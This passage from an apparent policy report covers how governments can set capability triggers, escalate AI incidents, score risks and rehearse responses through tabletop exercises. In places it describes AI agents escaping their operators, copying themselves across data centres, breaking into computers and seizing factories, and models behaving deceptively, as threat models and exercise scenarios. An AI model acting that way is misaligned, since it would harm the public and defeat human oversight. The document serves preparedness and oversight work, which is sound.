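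A poorly chosen measure can make a jump look even bigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company in none of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in six. A government that counted only completed attacks would have had no warning. The average number of steps completed would have been a better signpost, because it can rise before any model completes the attack.

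Shortening the time a government needs to respond helps more than improving the forecast. Cutting that time from 18 months to six raises the trigger from 1/23 of the danger level to about a third. At that level the evidence is much stronger, and fewer people will call the action premature. Parliament can shorten the response time by passing the law early and leaving the power unused until the trigger is reached.

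### The cost of false alarms

An early trigger will often lead to action against a danger that never arrives. Under the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting, a government acts when the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. The break-even sum in the stolen-model example is one case of this rule. A £50 million measure that would avoid a £5 billion loss is worth taking if the probability of the danger is above 1 per cent.

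Most alarms will then be false. If the probability is 2 per cent each time the government acts, it will act 50 times on average, at a total cost of £2.5 billion, to avoid one loss of £5 billion. The benefit is twice the cost, but ministers will have to defend 49 orders that appear pointless. People may also stop obeying them. If only half of organisations still install the fixes, the measure avoids only £2.5 billion of the loss and the break-even probability rises to 2 per cent, so the government no longer gains on average by acting.

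More expensive measures need stronger evidence. Shutting down data centres at a cost of £2 billion, to avoid the same £5 billion loss, is worthwhile only if the probability of that loss is above 40 per cent. A government can attach both measures to one signpost, with a low level triggering urgent fixes and a much higher one triggering the shutdown. Average costs are a poor guide to losses from which a country might never recover, so a government can reasonably act on those at a lower probability than the rule gives.

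### If-then commitments

AI companies began adopting triggers of their own in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, explained how they work in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready.

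Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model gave that person a better than 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer could offer it only where safeguards reliably stopped even determined users from getting the advice. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. Nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so developers use easier tests and can apply the protections when a model comes close.

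People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the commitment, because those who expect it never to arrive lose little beyond the cost of testing. Karnofsky thought the same approach could make arguments about open-weight models more specific, though he warned that some risks might justify protecting closed models but not giving up open ones. He didn't expect voluntary promises to hold back companies in a race, and suggested that early promises include an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to overtake the company. He also thought the approach suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

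### How company thresholds have diverged

All the leading developers have since promised to set thresholds, and laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require them to publish safety frameworks. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found that outsiders can't easily compare the thresholds, or tell when a model has crossed one, because they differ so much. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect from it, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Companies also differ in how often they test and how wide a safety margin they leave, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

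Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In an earlier version of its safety policy, the company identified the risk but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in the February 2026 revision without setting a threshold.

Two releases in April 2026 showed the practical difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI judged that the model had reached its "High" threshold, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the attack six times but did not trigger any measures under the company's policy. Anthropic still gave defenders early access, but it did so voluntarily, and no regulator or customer could have insisted on it beforehand.

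A company can also reword a threshold when a model reaches it. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, read literally, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons would cover "many models already", and that it would probably revise the wording. It is sensible to fix a badly worded threshold, but a threshold gives the public little protection if the company can rewrite it when a model reaches it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the company's process for such decisions was "breaking down". Outsiders can check only part of that process. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on evidence the company had not published.

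*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum for cyberattacks, under which any model that completes AISI's 32-step attack even once, within a fixed computing budget, would need extra protections. Both April models would have reached it. The paper found too little evidence to set a number for biology. The cyber minimum is clear, but a model could reach it through a single lucky run. Downloadable models almost certainly reach it already, so regulators would have to keep moving to harder tests.

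### When an incident should go to other countries

Governments also need triggers for incidents that have already happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

1. AI helped cause the incident.
2. No exemption applies, such as one for military uses.
3. The incident involves help with mass-casualty weapons, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control over a model. Any of these means immediate escalation, even if nobody has come to harm.
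4. The incident shares a cause with earlier ones, in which case officials assess them together.
5. The harm is severe.
6. Containing it requires several countries.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that exists elsewhere.

Officials then escalate the incident, alert other countries or discard it. In a trial on ten cases, the criteria led to escalation in five, an alert in two and no international response in three. They worked well for a state-backed espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

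Current laws would miss some of these cases. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Under such a rule, the company in the stolen-model example might not have to report the theft until the hospitals had suffered damage. The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require a country to report a single case of smallpox.

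Rules that treat each incident separately miss harms that add up. Every hour at its peak, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people who had not consented. Any one image might rate as moderate harm, but the total harm was severe. European financial regulation already requires banks to combine incidents that have the same cause.

Some harms happen all the time, so a trigger that responded to any case would always be on. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators set a normal range for such figures and act on unusual rises, as banks do with fraud. Companies would first have to agree on definitions and report continuously.

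The same team designed the criteria and judged the cases, and other assessors might have judged them differently. The criteria also can be applied only after someone notices the incident. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August, and no escalation rule would have helped before then.

### Proposals to limit the models themselves

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to train models beyond shared limits until safety monitoring catches up. He would measure the limits in perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has never seen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reported OpenAI's own figures for the logarithm of perplexity, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. On the usual natural-log scale, 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely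 continuations. Models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 2.1 continuations.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, turned this into a general proposal. Companies would limit how capable AI may become relative to people, raise those limits over time, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. In a short commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) thought this amounted to saying there were no limits.

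Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so their scores aren't comparable. The measure also doesn't capture what a model learns after its initial training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's figures put OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at almost the same logarithm, about 0.904, but at 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan wrote that a limit on initial training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards models for high-scoring answers, and that this "may be a more dangerous path."

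Kaplan works for a competitor, but his example is persuasive because a limit on perplexity would have treated two very different models the same way. As a trigger, OpenAI's proposal has a measure and a condition for moving on, but it has no one independent to do the measuring and no one with the power to enforce it. Kaplan's post raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies. Governments could supply those evaluators and require every company to run the same hidden test on finished models.

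### When people dispute the measurement

Mengesha and colleagues raise the main objection to triggers, which is that people may argue about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, and do nothing in the meantime. They point to climate negotiations, where such disputes have blocked joint action. Delay is harmful when capabilities grow quickly. If capabilities double every four months, they grow to 2.8 times their previous level during a six-month argument.

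The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone writing if-then commitments in 2020 would have called for a pause once AI models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done so, or come close, and development has continued. Nobody made those commitments, so the argument relies on a guess about what people would have written. The post is still a fair warning that alarming behaviour can come to seem normal.

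Choosing who will decide when to act helps only a little. A 2024 proposal, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, would have left AI safety institutes to decide when AI was too close to loss of control. A commenter objected that this put off the crucial details. Without an agreed test and threshold, the institutes would have the same dispute in their own meetings.

Companies have taken precautions without establishing whether a model had reached a danger threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold for biology although it had no definitive evidence, and Anthropic provisionally did much the same with Claude Opus 4. A government could make this caution a rule. If AISI couldn't rule out that a model had reached the threshold, the protections would apply until the developer showed that it hadn't. This would give the developer, which usually has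 the best evidence, a reason to share it.

The objection applies least to measures that are useful whatever the threshold. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, though the pilot was small. Stopping a model from running was useful in fewer scenarios but more often decisive.

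An automatic trigger for a measure as drastic as a shutdown could do great damage if the measurement were wrong, and ministers probably wouldn't obey it. A better trigger would require the responsible minister, within 48 hours of AISI's finding, to order the shutdown or give Parliament written reasons for refusing. People could still dispute the finding, but the minister would have to decide by the deadline anyway.

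## Working out what the state must be able to do

A minister with 48 hours to order a shutdown needs a law that permits the order and staff who know which data centres to call. Nobody can arrange either in that time, so officials have to decide well beforehand what the state must be able to do. In Britain they usually start from the national risk register, which is less useful for AI than for floods.

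### How officials score a risk

The British government keeps its full National Security Risk Assessment secret, but it published a public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. For each risk, a department writes a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. The department scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and outside experts challenge the scores. The impact score is based on the most severe of seven kinds of consequence, so an attack that kills nobody can still score highly for its economic cost.

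Published accounts differ on how far ahead departments look. The two-year cut-off for emerging risks comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who cite sources from 2018 and 2021 for it. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) refers to "the next two to five years". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that departments assess malicious risks such as cyberattacks over two years, because those can change quickly, and all other risks over five.

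The same score therefore stands for different yearly likelihoods. The table converts them, assuming that the chance is the same every year.

| Score | Likelihood over the whole period | Per year, malicious risk | Per year, other risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13% | 1–6% |
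| 5 | Over 25% | Over 13% | Over 6% |

A cyberattack on a water company and a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen both score 4, but the yearly range for the attack is about two and a half times as high. A reader comparing the scores would miss this difference.

### Where AI appears in the register

Officials divide risks into acute ones, such as a fire or a terrorist attack, which happen suddenly, and chronic ones, which cause harm over many years. They treat AI as chronic, like climate change. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, which officials assess using a separate method. Departments must also show how chronic risks could make their acute ones worse. AI therefore appears in the register mainly as something that makes other emergencies more likely, for example by letting less skilled people launch cyberattacks.

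The July 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register added cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that officials gave all three a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a "moderate" impact, which allows for up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. A water company that lost control of its systems might need several months to recover. The register also has a new entry for a large accidental IT failure, which draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

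The public risk register can lag behind the classified assessment. According to a document published by a UK parliamentary committee, officials were adding an attack on police systems to the classified assessment while the public register still lacked it. Hospitals and councils that plan from the register may be using an outdated list.

The Cabinet Office's list of additions has no separate entry for loss of control. In February 2026 a minister had answered a question in Parliament about whether the next edition would include it. The answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), was that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept a separate AI risk register that did include loss of control.

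Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for its effects on jobs or public trust, but much less sense for an agent that breaks into other organisations' computers on a particular night, as happened several times in 2026. One argument for the present arrangement is that the register requires a likelihood, and nobody has a good estimate for loss of control. Estimating it over several years is even harder. If the length of task that AI can do keeps doubling every four months, it will double six times in two years and 15 times in five, so a single five-year score would have to cover extremely different systems. Still, departments need something definite to plan against. Officials could add an entry for an AI agent that its operator cannot stop and give it a wide likelihood range, as they already do for the IT failure, which has a range from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent.

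### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

A government can put a risk at the top of its register and still be unprepared for it. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded that the UK had been "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency" of any kind. In her statement for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), she said that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019, people in Britain and abroad had widely believed that the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic.

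The reasonable worst case was an influenza pandemic. Officials knew another disease might come instead, but the Cabinet Office has since explained that they assumed a plan for influenza would largely work for any other disease that spread easily through the air. That assumption failed because people without symptoms could pass on COVID-19.

The inquiry found five major flaws in how the government assessed risks. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts, the first was too much reliance on the single influenza scenario. The second was planning that focused on dealing with the impact of a pandemic. Hallett also found that health and social care were running at close to or beyond capacity in normal times. A plan that counts every nurse on staff can therefore overstate how many are free to respond.

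Officials have since rewritten the worst case as a more general pandemic that covers all five routes by which diseases spread. They are also reviewing whether to give each risk several scenarios, and will apply the results from 2027. Several scenarios would probably help more than one general one. A plan for "a serious AI incident" would be too vague for anyone to know what to buy or which law to pass, while a plan for one particular theft would be too narrow, as the influenza plan was.

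### Capability-based planning

Defence planners take many specific scenarios, work out what the government would need to do in each, and develop the abilities that come up most often or matter most. Mengesha and colleagues adapted this method for AI in summer 2026.

The team began with four threats: loss of control, biological misuse, cyberattacks, and AI that helps a small group concentrate power. For each threat, they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for published scenarios to fit every combination of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether somebody intended the outcome, whether only a few people or many had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. This gives eight combinations per threat and 32 in total, but the collection has only 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures). When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team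 preferred the more severe.

They then listed 65 response capabilities, each an action on a target, such as "contain a deployed model" or "restore infrastructure". This format forces planners to be specific. "Improve AI resilience" would not qualify, because it doesn't name anything an official could actually do.

Raters consider each capability in each scenario and answer five questions.

| Rating | Question | Answer |
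|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (hardly at all) to 3 (decisively) |
| Side effects | How much harm would the action itself do? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe) |

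If a capability isn't applicable, the raters leave the other four answers blank. They also have to decide when the government would act. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to a rented computer at two in the morning and the company tells the government at eight. Containment is needed from two, but raters judge its effect from eight, the earliest time officials know enough to act. If the action could no longer reach the agent by then, the raters use a later time when it could.

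To rank the capabilities from their ratings, the government has to choose a decision rule. Under the no-regret rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario where it is applicable, its effectiveness is rated at least 2 and its side effects are rated no more than 2. Under the worst-case rule, only scenarios that threaten human existence count, and a capability earns a point if it is necessary there and its effectiveness is rated at least 2.

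### Three capabilities in four scenarios

The ratings in this example are invented. The number after each scenario is its severity, from 1 for a national emergency to 3 for a threat to human existence.

| Scenario | Call departments and companies together | Order data centres to stop running a model | Restore services from backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies use a stolen model against hospitals (1) | Effect 2, side effects 1 | Effect 1, side effects 2 | Effect 3, side effects 1, necessary |
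| Criminals use a downloaded model against a water company (1) | Effect 2, side effects 1 | Effect 1, side effects 2 | Effect 3, side effects 1, necessary |
| Terrorists release a pathogen made with AI help (2) | Effect 3, side effects 1, necessary | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| An agent copies itself to data centres in many countries (3) | Effect 2, side effects 1 | Effect 3, side effects 3, necessary | Effect 1, side effects 1 |

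Under the no-regret rule, calling people together scores in all four scenarios, restoring services scores in two, and the order to data centres scores in none. In the first two scenarios, the attackers run the model on computers that a British order can't reach. In the last, the order works, but it also cuts off hospitals that depend on the same data centres.

The worst-case rule reverses the result because it counts only the last scenario, where the order to data centres is the only capability that scores. A government that could afford two of the three capabilities and used only the no-regret rule would therefore be unable to stop the agent.

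Using both rules would be better. The government would buy the cheap measures that help in nearly every scenario, then add whatever else the worst case requires. The ratings can also change. If hospitals had backup systems in another data centre, the order's side effects might fall from 3 to 2, and the order would then score once under the no-regret rule.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They don't claim the ratings are representative, and they treat the resulting order of priorities as tentative.

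Coordination ranked near the top under most rules, but mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, or about one. Stopping deployed models was decisive in 32 per cent, or about nine, the highest share of any capability. Coordination may rank highly partly because it is a broad category. Almost every crisis calls for "mobilising institutions", but if the team had split this into specific tasks, such as telephoning the water companies, each would have applied in fewer scenarios.

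The most worrying result is that in some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If each of the 12 works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is only 89 per cent. If the finding is right, a government that builds half the set gains very little, and it should look for ways to make the response depend on fewer capabilities. The finding may be wrong, since "necessary" here means that one or two people couldn't think of a substitute.

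Raters also judged whether governments could improvise each capability or would have to prepare it in advance. They judged preparation necessary in 62 per cent of capability-scenario pairings for loss of control, compared with 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. This is plausible, because public health agencies and cyber responders already exist, while no comparable body has experience of containing an AI system. The four capabilities needed only in scenarios that threatened human existence were all forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

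The team checked its scenarios against the Government Office for Science's five worlds for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of them, but only about 14 per cent fitted the Slow Burn world. The list therefore applies mostly to worlds where AI keeps improving. That focus is easier to defend now that AI has passed some of the limits Slow Burn assumed.

The method has two gaps that are larger problems than its small number of ratings. It identifies what governments would need but doesn't measure what any particular government has, and it doesn't establish when to act, so officials still have to set triggers separately. The shortage of ratings is much easier to fix. Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios takes 1,820 assessments. If three people each spent 15 minutes on every assessment, the total would be 1,365 hours, or about eight months of one person's working time. That was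 too much for a small research team over a summer, but a government could easily staff it.

### American and British precedents

Both governments have made such lists for other emergencies. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security published its Target Capabilities List, derived from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that this made the list favour terrorism over other threats. The scenarios also stayed the same for years after the threats had changed. An AI list would go out of date much faster, so whoever maintains it needs a fixed date for revising both the scenarios and the ratings.

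Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment tested 23 emergency capabilities to see whether the government could cope with the common consequences of its reasonable worst-case scenarios. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office has reported only that it is acting on "systemic findings", so outsiders can't tell which capabilities fell short. A separate assessment of local emergency services has covered areas such as cyberattacks, telecoms failures and the loss of water supplies.

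Planning for consequences is a good way to avoid the influenza mistake. If the water stops, people need bottled water whether the cause is a burst main or an AI agent. But the British assessment starts from worst cases in a register that treats AI as a chronic risk. Planners can use it to test whether the country could restore its water supply after an AI-enabled attack, but it gives them no reason to check whether anyone could find the agent responsible, obtain a copy for testing or make a cloud company disconnect it.

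Adding AI scenarios to the existing assessment would be quicker than creating a new one. Many of the 23 capabilities would need little change. The new work would mostly concern AI companies, cloud providers and the models themselves, where the pilot's raters thought governments were least able to improvise.

### Measures to take first

A no-regret action helps in most scenarios and does little harm in any. Some measures come close to having no downside, but the term is slightly misleading because every measure uses money and staff, and the pilot's rule allows side effects that are significant but not severe.

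Mengesha and colleagues propose two low-cost measures. The government could choose a lead institution in advance for each type of AI crisis. It could also check whether its officials have working contacts at AI companies, their suppliers and customers, and regulators in allied countries. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the pandemic, when they should have had them beforehand.

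Using AI to repair the government's own software is another good candidate. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament on 12 October (Narayan, 2026), reports that two British pilot programmes found and dealt with 1,352 security flaws in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. The government is extending the work. The repairs will help against criminal gangs, foreign states and AI agents in badly configured tests, and they would have been worth making even if AI progress had stopped.

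A law allowing ministers to shut down data centres is less clearly a no-regret measure than a tested telephone list. Passing it takes few resources, and the power does no direct harm while it is unused. But using it could do a great deal of harm, and a future government might use it for something other than stopping a runaway model. Parliament should probably still pass such a law before a crisis, with a narrow definition of when ministers may use it.

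### The gaps found in 2024

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for gaps in the US government's ability to respond to AI emergencies. They wrote three scenarios and asked how officials would find out about each emergency and what they could do. In the first, a company loses control of a system that is making AI research ten times faster. In the second, a foreign power steals the weights of a similar system. In the third, people bypass the safeguards on a published model and use it to develop a biological weapon.

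In the first scenario, officials should halt development, secure the weights and gather experts within 48 hours. This might not happen, for several reasons. Worried employees at the company didn't know whom in government to contact. Government testers had access to unreleased models only if companies chose to give it. The National Preparedness Report, which reviews how ready the United States is for emergencies, did not mention AI risks. The recommendations were regular interviews with researchers at the leading companies, inspectors based inside those companies, a hotline with trained staff, and an AI emergency unit.

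For the second scenario, they found that a government could do very little after the theft, so most of the useful work has to happen beforehand, such as limiting access to the weights and keeping them on isolated networks. A capability list that covers only crisis response would omit these precautions.

The study is more than two years old, and parts of it are out of date. Its first scenario assumes that AI is already making research at the company two to three times faster. If METR is right about the speed-up at Anthropic, this is now nearly true. The United States has also since lost one of the sources of warning that the study relied on, because the revoked executive order on large training runs had also required developers to tell the federal government about their security measures and safety test results.

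Other gaps have narrowed, though often in a different country from the one that Wasil and colleagues studied.

| Gap in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies had few duties to report incidents | Partly closed. Mengesha and colleagues list reporting duties in force under EU law since August 2026 and Californian law since January, with New York's to follow in January 2027 |
| Testers depended on companies for access | Still open in Britain. AISI is testing unreleased models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but ministers had to work with the companies and the US government to keep that access |
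| Governments had too few specialists | Much improved in Britain, where AISI has more than 100 technical staff |
| Governments had no plan for an AI emergency | Britain is writing one |

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the new incident-reporting laws depend on whoever receives a company's report being able to work out the cause, contain the damage and repair it. Without that ability, officials learn about an emergency sooner but can't do much more about it.

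Britain's classification of AI as a chronic risk left a further gap in its preparations. Citing work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Mengesha and colleagues wrote that the National Capabilities Assessment was the only active route by which the government could prepare for a sudden AI emergency. A second route opened in October, when Narayan announced that officials were drawing up plans with the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI for how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He described this as "taking the first steps", so Britain doesn't yet have a finished plan.

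Ministers were also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. One idea was a system for identifying and reporting near misses. This would improve on rules that apply only after someone has been harmed, because most of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did limited damage but showed where controls had failed.

The plan for AI agents should cover theft and criminal use as well as accidental misbehaviour. If a model was stolen, a criminal downloaded one or an agent exceeded its instructions, someone would have to trace the system, find out which computers it was running on and persuade or compel their owners to act. Officials could write one set of instructions for all three cases, but they would need separate instructions for computers abroad, where a British order has no force and the quickest remedy may be to call an allied government.

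## Testing plans in exercises

Governments use tabletop exercises to find faults in contingency plans that look complete on paper, such as reliance on a telephone that nobody answers at night. Officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. In a couple of hours, they may discover that two departments each expected the other to call the cloud company, or that nobody knows which minister can sign the order.

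### Designing an exercise

Suppose the British government has a plan for responding to the theft of an AI model. The company calls a duty officer, AISI confirms that somebody is running the stolen model in a British data centre, lawyers confirm the minister has the power to intervene, and the minister decides whether to have the data centre cut off the customer. The plan allows six hours for all this.

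The designers start with the decision they want to test. Here it could be whether the minister should give the order when two hospitals use the same data centre. With a looser topic, such as "responding to AI theft", the group could talk without deciding anything. An article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, advises organisers to repeat the purpose until it is clear to every participant, and to work out beforehand which responses the teams will debate.

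The participants should be the people who would handle a real theft: the duty officer, the minister, a government lawyer, and staff from AISI, the NCSC and the health service. The AI company and the cloud provider should also take part, because they would have most of the information. A deputy should sometimes stand in for the minister, since a theft during the August holidays may well reach the deputy first.

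The designers then write down what has really happened in the story and decide how much of it the players learn, and when.

| Time in the story | What the players learn | What the designers hold back until someone asks |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The company reports unusual copying from its servers | The thieves have a complete set of weights |
| Hour 3 | A hospital's booking system fails | The cause is a faulty update, not the theft |
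| Hour 5 | AISI suspects that the model is running in a British data centre | Two hospitals use the same data centre |
| Day 3 | The model is running in a data centre abroad | An allied government will help, but only if a minister asks |

Officials who don't ask who else uses the data centre will accidentally cut off two hospitals. The faulty update tests whether they blame the theft for everything that goes wrong that day. *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology in which players had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, and later also saw signs of foreign interference.

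Most exercises have two or three turns. After the group decides, the designers advance the story, usually so that the first answer is no longer enough. In the example, the order works, but by day 3 the thieves have moved abroad and the officials need another way to stop them.

A notetaker records each decision, who made it, under what authority, and what information people wanted but couldn't get. The times below are invented examples. In an exercise, they would be counted in hours within the scenario and based on how long the participating officials say each step would take.

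| Step | Time in the plan | Time in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The company reaches the duty officer | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| AISI confirms that the stolen model is running | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Lawyers confirm the minister's power | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| The minister decides | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Total | 6 hours | 12 hours |

The legal question took up five of the six lost hours. The government could have lawyers write the opinion and a draft order now, then repeat the exercise with different officials to see whether the total falls to about seven hours.

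A tabletop exercise can't show that equipment works, so somebody still has to run live tests, such as phoning the duty officer at three in the morning and asking the cloud provider to disconnect a test customer. *Train as you fight*, a November 2026 CyberScoop commentary, argues that checklists and response plans are not enough and that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to expose blind spots.

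### Tests and awareness sessions

Many events that organisers call exercises are awareness sessions, meant to get busy people to take a problem seriously. These sessions can be worth holding, but participants cannot fail them. In a test, organisers bring together the people who would carry out a written plan and state beforehand what would count as failure, such as taking more than six hours to reach a decision.

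Some exercises fall between the two. When no plan exists, researchers can put people in a simulated crisis to find out what they would want from one. The results can help whoever writes the plan, but they don't show whether it would work. A good report makes clear which kind of exercise it describes. For instance, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* lists questions that its exercise was not designed to answer.

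### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has published unusually detailed accounts of its AI exercises, most of which were of this exploratory kind. It had used the same format earlier to study nuclear proliferation, and then for an exercise on information warfare that it ran six times between January and June 1995, refining it each time, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

In the AI version, 10 to 16 people play the department heads who advise the American president on national security. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and unfolds over two turns. The exercise lasts two hours and players don't need to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

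Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times from spring 2025. It opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

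In the first turn, the players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would have been very damaging. The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

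All four groups wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whom to call at the companies that owned them. They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, backups for essential services, and a channel to Beijing set up in advance. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks that everyone planned to use to coordinate.

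The players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Two groups also worried about security and civil rights if the government required shutdown switches in many products.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which the crisis is a race rather than an attack. Six groups learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support.

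The players had no way to check either claim. They also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted to move fast, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American progress or slowing China's, while those who worried most about safety would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Many proposals to help American companies were practical, including investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data.

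*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of an exercise in which 119 officials, analysts and specialists took part. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, causing a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to obtain similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or merely added to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people most likely to misuse them. They also struggled to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

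Their highest priority was better surveillance to give earlier warning of disease outbreaks. This is sensible because it helps whichever side is right about AI, and it also helps against a natural pandemic. But surveillance detects a virus only once it is already spreading. A government that adopted only this recommendation would do nothing at the earlier stages, when it could still prevent an attack.

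### FlowGPT and its open-weight rival

In the European exercises, senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers who had to deal with a model that their own state had paid for. Each of the three sessions had 15 to 20 officials. RAND Europe ran the exercises with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in July.

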